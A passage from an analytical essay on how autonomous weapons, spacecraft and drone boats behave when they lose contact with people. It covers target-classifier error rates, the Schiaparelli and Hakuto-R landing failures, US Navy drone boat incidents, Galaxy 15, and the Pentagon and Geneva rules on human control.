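A limit on time needs only a clock. Engineers can measure how far a clock drifts, and an enemy can't easily alter one inside a flying weapon. A limit on place needs an estimate of position, which jamming and spoofing can corrupt. A limit on the type of target requires the weapon to interpret its surroundings correctly every time a new object comes into view, even when an enemy has arranged them to mislead it.

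Article 36 points out that a profile only approximates what people intend. A weapon with a pressure sensor detects only weight, so a cow may match its profile of an enemy soldier. The profile of a weapon that homes in on engine heat will match civilian lorries as well as armoured vehicles. Designers can narrow the profile, but a very narrow one misses real targets with slightly unusual readings.

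A weapon with a learned target profile may make fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes are harder for a commander to predict. A commander who knows that a weapon reacts to hot engines can predict that it will also react to a bus. With a neural network, Article 36 warns, people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and the objects it wrongly flags may look nothing like the target to a person.

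### How rare targets turn small errors into wrong strikes

Suppose a weapon searches an area that contains 200 vehicles, only one of them a valid target. Its classifier, the software that assigns each object to a class, flags the valid target 95% of the time. It also flags each of the other 199 vehicles with a probability of 1%. On average, it flags 0.95 valid targets and 1.99 other vehicles per search, so the share of flagged vehicles that are wrong is

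$$\frac{199 \times 0.01}{0.95 + 199 \times 0.01} = \frac{1.99}{2.94} \approx 68\%.$$

The classifier correctly rejects 99% of the vehicles that are not targets, but these so outnumber the targets that they still make up about two thirds of the vehicles it flags.

If people choose a smaller area that still contains the target, the weapon raises fewer false alarms and is just as likely to find the target. The next table also covers a weapon with one warhead that attacks the first vehicle it flags, assuming that it encounters vehicles in random order and that its errors are independent.

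| Vehicles in the area | Flagged vehicles that are wrong | Attacks a wrong vehicle, target present | Attacks a wrong vehicle, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68% | 58% | 87% |
| 20 | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The last column matters because targets move. If the one valid vehicle has left the area of 200 before the weapon arrives, the weapon will attack something else 87% of the time and abandon its mission the other 13%. A rule that the weapon must destroy itself if it finds no target does not prevent these attacks, because the classifier will have misidentified something as a target.

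A smaller area helps only if people know where the target is. Suppose they pick a tenth of the original area at random, with 20 vehicles in it and a 10% chance that it includes the target. Each mission then flags only a tenth as many vehicles, but over many missions 68% of those flagged are still wrong. If good intelligence lets people choose a small area that contains the target nine times out of ten, the figure drops to 18%.

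Limiting the search time has a similar effect where there is traffic. On a road that carries 100 vehicles an hour, a weapon scans 200 vehicles in two hours but only five in three minutes. Carrying a single warhead also limits the harm, because the weapon can destroy at most one wrong vehicle. A weapon that carries several and attacks everything it flags would hit an average of two wrong vehicles per search in the area with 200 vehicles.

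The alternative to a smaller area is a more accurate classifier. To keep the share of wrong vehicles down to 10% with 200 vehicles in the area, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,900 non-target vehicles. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, testers would need to show it about 5,600 non-target vehicles without a false alarm, and those vehicles would have to resemble the ones it meets in service.

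The 1% in the example also has to apply to a vehicle's whole time in view. At 30 images per second, a vehicle visible for ten seconds appears in 300 images. With an independent 1% chance of error on each image, the classifier would flag 95% of all vehicles at least once. Software can require repeated detections, but errors tend to repeat from one image to the next, as they do for a taxiing aircraft.

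### When the policy and the limit share a classifier

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two protections at once, such as a faulty detonator in the M85 bomblet. A weapon may have a policy that selects targets and a separate onboard limit that blocks attacks outside the permitted class. If both use the same classifier, the limit never blocks an attack on a misidentified vehicle, because an error that classifies a bus as a launcher affects both.

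An independent check would prevent most false alarms. If two classifiers had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag the same vehicle once in 10,000. In a group of 200 vehicles, the share of flagged vehicles that were wrong would fall from 68% to 2%. But if the second classifier repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share would still be 52%. This could easily happen when two networks learn from the same photographs and use the same camera. A different sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, would probably share fewer errors.

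Scaleout's method of measuring distance shows how a recognition error can also defeat a limit on place. A camera alone can't tell a small object nearby from a large one far away, so the software relies on the known size of each type of vehicle. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $W$ the vehicle's assumed length and $w$ its length in the image, the distance is

$$d = \frac{fW}{w}.$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a five-metre van seen from the side at 150 metres is about 33 pixels long. If the detector labels it as a 12-metre missile launcher, the formula gives a distance of 360 metres. If the permitted area begins 300 metres ahead, the software then places the van inside the area when it is actually outside, so the wrong label defeats both the target limit and the geofence.

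The drone could detect this particular mistake as it approaches. When it has flown 50 metres closer, the formula puts the van 240 metres ahead, or 290 metres from the starting point. A parked vehicle would seem to have moved 70 metres towards the drone, and a simple check could reject the estimate. Scaleout mentions a "gating mechanism" that improves the position estimate and may work this way, but doesn't explain what the mechanism rejects.

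### Decoys, surrender and changed surroundings

Decoys are made to match the target profile. If an area contains one real launcher and four convincing dummies, a classifier that makes no mistakes about other vehicles will still flag five objects, four of them dummies. A transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar can attract a Harpy, and a noise source could mislead an acoustic mine. An attacker that strikes a dummy in an empty field loses only a weapon, but the defender chooses where to put the dummy, and a strike on one beside occupied houses would endanger the people inside.

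Surrender can make an attack unlawful without changing what the weapon's sensors measure. If the crew of an armoured vehicle climb out with their hands up, the vehicle's shape and radar echo remain the same. A Harpy's receiver also can't detect who is standing next to the antenna. A human operator with a video feed might see these people and call off the attack.

Designers could add a second profile of things that a weapon must not attack, such as vehicles with a red cross. Article 36 is sceptical about this. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence that they are not, but this profile would protect only those that the sensors recognise. An ambulance with mud on its markings might not be protected. Commanders might also take more risks because they expected the weapon to avoid civilians.

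The surroundings can also change between when the drone finds a target and when it attacks. The Airolit S1 stores the last known position of a target it loses sight of. If the vehicle drives off at 10 m/s and the drone needs 30 seconds to get there, the vehicle may be 300 metres away, and another of similar shape may be closer. Scaleout's software records the time and confidence of the last sighting as a basis for deciding whether to continue the pursuit, which should help if the time allowed since that sighting is short.

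### Recognition in the field

There is little evidence on how well weapons recognise targets in service. Scaleout reports that its drone located targets to within one or two metres and kept pursuing them through gaps in detection. It also acknowledges that heavy fog made detection difficult for its models, and that camouflage and new types of target will degrade a model over time. It gives no false alarm rate, so nobody can do the calculation above for its drone.

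Ukrainian developers have chosen to train small models on small datasets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Small models suit cheap computers, and developers can presumably retrain them quickly, but a small dataset is likely to contain few of the harmless vehicles that a drone could mistake for a target. With target lock, a human operator has at least marked the object first. Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses points out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone without a link can base a strike only on the data it carries, which is a problem when battlefield conditions change fast.

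Scaleout's approach is to retrain outdated models on each unit's own observations and send the new versions to the drones without manual intervention. Retraining may well improve recognition, but it also changes the limit on targets, because the detector enforces that limit. Article 36 accepts changes between missions if people have approved the new target profile and the commander understands it, but it suggests banning profiles that change during a mission.

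A limit on target types can also fail to protect civilians if the people who write it include civilian objects. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that code on a recovered computer showed which categories of object the system was to recognise and attack. The system had reportedly learned to recognise a petrol station's propane tanks, which are normally civilian property, so perfect recognition would not have protected civilians there.

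### The case for crude profiles in small areas

Defenders of these weapons argue that a simple profile can be good enough if people tightly restrict the area and time. Article 36 partly agrees, saying that cruder profiles may need stricter control of the setting in which a weapon operates. In the example, the same mediocre classifier attacked a wrong vehicle 58% of the time among 200 vehicles and 2% of the time among five. If all five were military vehicles, even that mistake would harm no civilians.

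Older guided missiles have had such restrictions for decades. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes missiles that, usually after a lot of mission planning, look for a specific target in a specific area and abort if they find no match. According to the article, these limits have spared the missiles the moral scrutiny that fully autonomous weapons attract. There is also a humanitarian argument for a weapon that homes in on a single vehicle, because it can use a much smaller warhead, while artillery aimed at the same area would hit whatever was there.

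Another advantage of a crude profile is that its mistakes are predictable. Planners who know that a mine reacts to any submarine can order their own submarines to stay away. When they don't know what errors a neural network will make, they can guard against them only by keeping everything they value out of the area.

The argument depends on people knowing what is in the area, and their knowledge starts to go out of date at launch. Little is likely to change during a 35-second Brimstone flight. A Harpy that circles for two hours leaves time for a family to park beside a radar, and people using a CAPTOR, which lies on the seabed for months, must forecast which submarines will pass. Even with so short a flight for Brimstone, British forces wanted a person to pick out each target in Iraq and Afghanistan, where military and civilian vehicles used the same roads. The manufacturer added a second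 seeker that follows a laser spot someone holds on the vehicle.

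## When stopping is not safe: spacecraft and drone boats

A missile that finds no target can default to not attacking. Many other machines have a similar default and stop to wait for help. The safety proof for a monitor assumes that such a fallback exists, and for most of a spacecraft's life it does.

### Safe mode

Safe mode is a spacecraft's standard response to a fault it can't correct by itself. Typical triggers are a low battery, an overheated component, an unexpected computer restart or a loss of orientation. Many spacecraft also enter safe mode if no command arrives from Earth for a set number of days.

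The response is much the same whatever the trigger. The computer stops its planned activities, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, and keeps a receiver on for commands from Earth. For example, a 600 watt-hour battery would run a spacecraft that draws 300 watts for two hours without sunlight. Switching off two thirds of the load would extend that to six hours, and once the panels face the Sun, the spacecraft can usually wait for weeks.

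Waiting works because a coasting spacecraft needs no steering from minute to minute and has nothing nearby to hit. But safe mode seldom repairs the underlying fault. It preserves the spacecraft until engineers work out what went wrong, so it delays external oversight rather than replacing it.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. According to I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*, the probe's main computer was receiving a large set of commands while compressing earlier science data. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the two tasks together overloaded it. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, stopped its observations and radioed Earth. It carries a nuclear generator, so it did not need to find the Sun for power.

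Controllers lost the signal from New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15, according to Sky & Telescope (2015). The signal takes about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the backup computer was transmitting before anyone here knew of a problem. People had to diagnose the problem, and each question and answer took nine hours. NASA found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft, only a timing flaw in the sequence of commands. Safe mode had protected New Horizons from its operators' mistake, and they restarted its observations on 7 July.

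A three-day pause did little harm that week, but during the flyby it would have lost most of the mission, because New Horizons was moving at about 14 km/s and could not turn back. It covered some 450,000 km in nine hours, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Controllers therefore used a separate "encounter mode" for the days around the flyby. If a fault had occurred, the computer would have tried to correct it and rejoin the timetable without waiting for instructions.

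### When the spacecraft has to finish the manoeuvre

Missing its observations would not have damaged New Horizons. A spacecraft that has to enter orbit around a planet has more to lose, because it arrives too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it and must brake with its engine. Its speed at closest approach is

$$v = \sqrt{v_\infty^2 + \frac{2\mu}{r}},$$

where $v_\infty$ is its speed relative to the planet while still far away, $\mu$ measures the strength of the planet's gravity and $r$ is the distance from the planet's centre.

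A spacecraft that approaches Mars at 3 km/s and passes about 400 km above the surface is travelling at 5.62 km/s at that point. Escape speed there is 4.75 km/s, so the spacecraft has to lose at least 0.87 km/s to enter orbit. If the engine slows it by 0.6 m/s every second, that takes about 24 minutes. If the computer enters safe mode after ten minutes and shuts the engine down, the spacecraft is still travelling at 5.26 km/s and leaves Mars for good. A request for help could easily take longer to reach Earth than the remaining 14 minutes of the burn.

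For such a manoeuvre, designers therefore turn off monitors for faults that can wait, such as a slightly warm battery, because a false alarm could lose the mission. They may keep a second computer running the same program, ready to take over within seconds. If the engine stops, the software tries to restart it or switches to a spare. Cassini, which entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, carried a second main engine for this purpose.

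Suppressing safe mode can be dangerous because some alarms are real. In December 2010, the Japanese probe Akatsuki began a 12-minute burn to enter orbit around Venus. After about two and a half minutes it swung out of its proper orientation, and its computer stopped the engine. A blocked valve had upset the fuel mixture and the engine's nozzle had broken, so continuing the burn might have destroyed the probe. Akatsuki flew past Venus and circled the Sun until December 2015, when engineers used its small steering thrusters to put it into orbit around Venus on the second attempt.

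Once a lander begins its final descent, it will reach the ground within minutes whatever its computer does, so it can survive only by completing the landing on its first attempt. That depends on its computer having the correct altitude and orientation.

### Schiaparelli accepted an impossible altitude

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli module reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its parachute opened and its heat shield came off as planned. The accounts of ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* and Lakdawalla (2016) make it possible to follow the error from the sensor to the crash:

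1. Shortly after the parachute opened, the sensor that measures rotation reached the top of its range. It stayed there for about one second, longer than engineers had expected.
2. The software added up the rotation readings to work out which way the module was pointing. It took the maximum reading as a true one, and its estimate of the module's orientation became badly wrong.
3. The radar altimeter worked correctly. But a radar measures distance along its beam, and the software has to multiply that distance by the cosine of the module's tilt to get a height. For a tilt of more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative.
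4. The computer therefore calculated that the module was below ground level.
5. It released the parachute and its cover, fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use on the surface.

The module was in fact about 3.7 km up. It fell freely and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h. The fall lasted well under a minute, far too short for help from Earth.

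If a rotation reading stays at 165 degrees per second for one second, the software will estimate that an upright module is almost upside down. The software compared the radar data with its own estimate before using them, and the two disagreed. After a few seconds it used the radar data anyway, because the module could not land without them. This rule was defensible, but the radar was not at fault.

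The inquiry board concluded that Schiaparelli had come very close to landing. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought it could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place, and lists poor computer modelling of the parachute's motion among the causes. Leonard David adds that the inquiry also listed mistakes in managing subcontractors and a weak approach to detecting and recovering from failures.

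In hindsight, it seems obvious that the computer should have rejected the negative altitude, because a module several kilometres up cannot be underground a moment later. It would also have been sensible to require independent evidence before releasing the parachute, because it cannot be reattached.

### Hakuto-R rejected a correct one

The Japanese company ispace's Hakuto-R lander crashed on the Moon in April 2023 because its software rejected a correct altitude reading that seemed implausible. On the way to its target inside the Atlas crater, the lander crossed the crater's rim, where the surface drops by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply.

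This reading differed from the altitude the software expected by more than its designers had allowed for. According to ispace, the software attributed the gap to a faulty sensor and ignored the sensor's readings from then on. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* explains that the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter really failed.

Without the altimeter, the computer relied on its own altitude estimate, which was far too low. The lander slowed to a touchdown speed of less than 1 m/s while still high above the crater floor. It used up its fuel and fell the last 5 km, according to Hit 96.7's *Altitude miscalculation caused crash of lunar lander carrying UAE rover*. A controlled descent from that height at 1 m/s would have taken 83 minutes. The fall took about 79 seconds, and with no air to slow it, the lander would have hit the ground at more than 450 km/h.

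ispace traced the mistake to a decision about the destination. The company had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The filter's tolerance may have been perfectly reasonable for flatter ground. People changed where the machine was going without changing an onboard limit that depended on it.

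A signal takes only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so distance was not the obstacle. But the lander's own estimate showed it close to the ground and descending gently. To intervene, controllers would have had to realise that the software was discarding the correct reading, and then override the software before the fuel ran out.

A stricter plausibility check might have saved Schiaparelli, and a looser one would probably have saved Hakuto-R. Designers can do better than adjust the threshold by having software readmit a rejected sensor once its readings have changed at a steady rate for several seconds. A broken altimeter often freezes or gives scattered readings, whereas Hakuto-R's readings should have settled into a steady rate of change after the jump. A terrain map would also have let the software predict the jump, as long as its estimate of the lander's position was roughly right.

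A large safety margin doesn't solve the problem for landers, either. A vehicle approaching a wall can brake early in case its sensor is wrong, and it loses only time. A lander runs out of fuel if it brakes too early and hits the ground at speed if it brakes too late. Late braking may explain the loss of ispace's next lander in June 2025. Science Japan (2025) reports that data stopped at an altitude of 192 metres while the lander was descending faster than planned, possibly because of a faulty altitude sensor.

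### Drone boats that idled

Unlike a lander, a boat can cut its engine and float. In open water with nobody nearby, this is about as good a fallback as any machine has. The US Navy's 2025 trials showed how much the safety of stopping depends on those conditions.

In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quoting a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them in.

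Accounts differ on how many boats stopped. The quoted passage could mean all 30, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same investigation, reports over a dozen. In its reply, reported in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril mentions only "several". Most likely, the Navy was launching 30 boats and more than a dozen failed.

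The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration at once. Anduril blamed a software fault, which it says it fixed before testing resumed, and argued that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. That argument is fair for testing in general, but the sailors were worried about the people on the water during the tests.

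Each boat did roughly what a Simplex monitor does when it can't accept a command, but too many did it at once. If 30 boats each had an independent 5% chance of stalling, the chance that more than a dozen would stall in the same exercise would be about one in 1.5 billion. Shared software makes simultaneous failure far more likely, and a fallback that relies on towing works only if there are enough towboats. While waiting for a tow, an idle boat drifts almost 2 km every hour in a current of half a metre per second.

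A stopped boat can also endanger boats that are still working. In a separate test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which involved boats built by the American companies Saronic and BlackSea. Both companies and the Navy declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

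A boat that follows another at 15 m/s needs about 71 m to stop if it reacts after one second and slows at 2 m/s². Stopping is therefore a safe fallback in a group only if the boats stay at least that far apart, which spreads the group out and makes it less useful in a fight.

An accident in June 2025 shows that it is not always safe for a boat to keep moving, either. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a boat under tow whose autonomy mode came on by mistake. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat. Unless the tow line was longer than that, the boat could not comply however it moved. It sped off and swerved from side to side until it capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. He could not take control of the boat, and another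 crew rescued him.

Idling would have been the right response in that case. A safety lock was meant to keep the autonomy mode off, but an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock by remote command. The boats later received a physical button that blocks remote commands to disable the lock.

### Boats without a link

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, says that connection problems had disrupted other tests in the weeks before. In April 2025, the network had also had trouble carrying the data needed to control many vehicles at once. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters.

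Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that a cheap, widely available network is worth the risk of an outage. He is probably right about surveillance boats in home waters. Off a hostile coast, however, an enemy who can jam the link can disconnect the boats deliberately and then capture them.

A stopped machine is easy to capture in waters like the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran seized an American Dive-LD underwater drone in September 2026. Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* reports that, according to the US military, the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes the drone, replied that its designers had expected some to be captured. The military also said that the drone had neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures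 U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). If Luckey and the military are both right, the loss was tolerable because people had planned for the drone to fail where they could not retrieve it.

Stopping is riskier when the boat is armed. On 17 July 2026, near the end of a Pacific exercise, the Navy drove a BlackSea boat with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The warhead worked as designed. If a boat like this idles on its way to the target, it becomes much like the drifting mines that the Hague Convention of 1907 restricted. A safe stop would need to disarm the warhead as well as cut the engine.

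### Galaxy 15, a satellite that would not switch off

Some machines do harm by continuing to operate normally. On 5 April 2010, the satellite company Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15, which relayed television channels to cable companies in North America. The satellite stopped responding to commands, but its transmitters stayed on and relayed any signal that reached them.

Galaxy 15 was in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. Many of them use the same frequencies, and dishes on the ground separate their signals by direction. Without commands to correct its orbit, Galaxy 15 drifted east. Whenever it came close to a working satellite, it could pick up signals meant for that satellite and rebroadcast them, disrupting reception on the ground. Operators of satellites along its path had to prepare for this. When it passed the television satellite AMC-11,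 the owner, SES, avoided disruption by moving AMC-11 and transmitting to it from a larger dish.

International radio rules require satellites to have a device that stops their transmissions on command. Galaxy 15 had one, but the unit that handled commands had failed. The satellite would still shut off if its battery ran out, but solar panels kept recharging the battery as long as the satellite pointed the right way, so it could not act as a time limit as it does in a mine. Engineers expected the satellite to lose its orientation, and then its power, by late summer. The battery ran flat on 23 December, more than eight months after Intelsat lost contact. The loss of power reset the command unit, and Intelsat regained control and put the satellite into safe mode.

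A timer that switched off the transmitters after seven days without a valid command would have silenced Galaxy 15 on 12 April, weeks before it neared AMC-11. The timer would have needed a circuit independent of the command unit. It could also have switched off a healthy satellite's transmitters during a long failure on the ground, but an operator with several ground stations should rarely be unable to send a command for a whole week.

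## Rules that require limits on time, area and targets

The radio rules that applied to Galaxy 15 required a shut-off that worked on command, which was useless once the satellite could no longer receive commands. Governments face the same problem when they write rules for weapons that select their own targets and may lose contact with their operators. The Pentagon has had such rules since 2012, though they bind only American forces. Government experts in Geneva spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of an international agreement.

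### Time and area in the Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon must complete engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

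Suppose a commander gives a drone 20 minutes to find a missile launcher, and it finds nothing. It could request another ten minutes over a working link, but if an enemy is jamming the link, it has to end the search. The directive doesn't specify what the drone should do then, so designers have to choose between landing, returning and self-destruction.

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited time but not area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, writes in *Noteworthy* (2023) that the newer wording means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either. If a commander wanted a weapon like Harpy to search all 785,000 square kilometres within its range until its fuel ran out, the search would still be consistent with the commander's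 intentions. The directive also excludes mines, for which Amended Protocol II at least sets deadlines in days.

Scharre points out that the standard of proof became weaker in 2023. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon would keep to its limits, and now must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure how a neural network will behave against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

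### Lost communications in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version had a lost-link rule for uncrewed vehicles carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. If communications failed or deteriorated, these weapons were not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone with target lock would comply if it lost its link and continued towards the vehicle its operator had marked, but not if it switched to a different one.

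The 2023 version drops this rule, but the practical effect may be small. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from special approval only if its designers don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails therefore needs approval, as it would have under the 2012 version.

The old rule was more useful to engineers because it named a situation they had to design for, and testers could reproduce that situation by switching off a transmitter. The new wording depends on what the designers intended, so it is less clear how it applies to a drone that loses its link and then switches to the wrong truck because of a tracking error.

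A change to the rules for supervised defensive weapons may matter more. Both versions let certain weapons fire at incoming threats without special approval, as long as an operator can intervene. Scharre explains that the 2012 version required people to be at the same location, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Since 2023, these weapons can also guard uncrewed boats and vehicles, or defend a base while operators supervise remotely over a network. If the link fails, nobody is close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

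### How a weapon gets approved

Other autonomous weapons go through a senior review:

1. The armed service that wants the weapon determines whether it needs a review. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They verify, among other things, that it keeps to the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.
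3. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that someone will monitor changes in how and where forces use it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
4. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

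The design review explicitly covers the limit on time and area, but the review before service does not. Although the general policy still applies, the senior officials don't have to confirm separately that the finished weapon stops when and where its designers promised.

Some weapons that find their own target do not need the review. The directive counts a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets come into its view. Crews can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a model of tank. A missile like Brimstone would therefore need senior review if crews meant to send it to look for any tank in a valley, but not if they fired it only at columns they had already found.

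In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The waiver doesn't cover the general rule on time and area, so that rule could apply to a weapon that no senior official has checked for compliance. The 2012 version didn't allow the legal review to be waived; the 2023 version doesn't include that restriction, although it separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

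Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement.

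The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one privately. It had already revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine, approved in April, anticipates that American forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

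The presidential memorandum also requires AI for national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. People cannot do either for a weapon while it is out of contact. Such a weapon meets the definition only if its onboard monitor counts, or if corrective action can wait until after the mission.

### What the Geneva draft asks for

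The Geneva experts worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the mine protocol. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

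- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- The weapon allows timely deactivation "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.
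- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The ban on changing mission parameters may not cover a weapon that keeps training its recognition network in flight. If the mission file permits attacks on missile launchers, training can change which objects the network classifies as launchers without changing the file. The ban prevents this only if the network's weights count as mission parameters and the change counts as significant.

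The word "should" applies to all five measures. Under a later paragraph, states "must" take them into account when they design and use these weapons, but a state could consider a measure, reject it and still comply.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists both the report and a further draft from June. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the week after the report was adopted, records its presentation by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. He said the agreed elements still included a requirement for human judgement and control, with measures to put it into practice, but he did not go through the measures one by one.

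Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The December wording therefore may not be what states finally agreed. The general requirement survived, but neither speaker said what happened to the limits on time and area or to "and/or".

### Can a timer stand in for a person?

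The December wording on deactivation matters most for weapons out of reach. Consider an armed drone with enough fuel for two hours, which an enemy begins to jam five minutes into its mission:

| Equipment | Meets "and/or" | Would meet "and" | After jamming starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link only | Yes | No | Can attack until its fuel runs out |
| 20-minute self-destruct timer only | Yes | No | Can attack for 15 more minutes |
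| Link and timer | Yes | Yes | Can attack for 15 more minutes |

In ordinary English, "and/or" means that either is enough, so a timer can replace a person who is able to intervene. A government that disagreed could point out that the list of measures is not exhaustive and that the general requirement for human control still applies. It might argue that appropriate control on a busy road means that someone can call off the attack. Another government could reply that, under the draft, limits on time and area are a way to control a weapon's effects. Both readings are reasonable, and the ambiguity may have made the wording easier to accept.

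The same wording also allows a radio link in place of an onboard mechanism, which is the worse gap for a jammed weapon. The drone with only a link satisfies the measure on the test range, but once jammed, it has nothing to stop it for almost two hours. A timer can't be added after the jamming starts, even if the drone arguably no longer allows timely deactivation at that point.

Changing "and/or" to "and" would require both an onboard mechanism and the ability to intervene, which would rule out many weapons with short flights, along with undersea weapons that have no reliable link. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a homing missile that flies for 35 seconds leaves little time to intervene. A more workable rule might always require the onboard mechanism and require the ability to intervene only on missions longer than a few minutes.

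Self-destruct timers would also need a deadline and a maximum failure rate, as scatterable mines have. The December draft sets neither, so a drone could still qualify if its timer took a month to destroy it or failed half the time.

### The decision of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Early on 21 November, they gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

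Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing a Swiss broadcaster, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

Russia had explained in September that it considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, it also calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. A state could then declare that a timer and a geofence are enough. The American position has long centred on "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase in Directive 3000.09 that allows similar discretion.

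The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has asked for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and for human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It therefore treats onboard limits and external oversight as separate requirements, and a weapon has to meet both.

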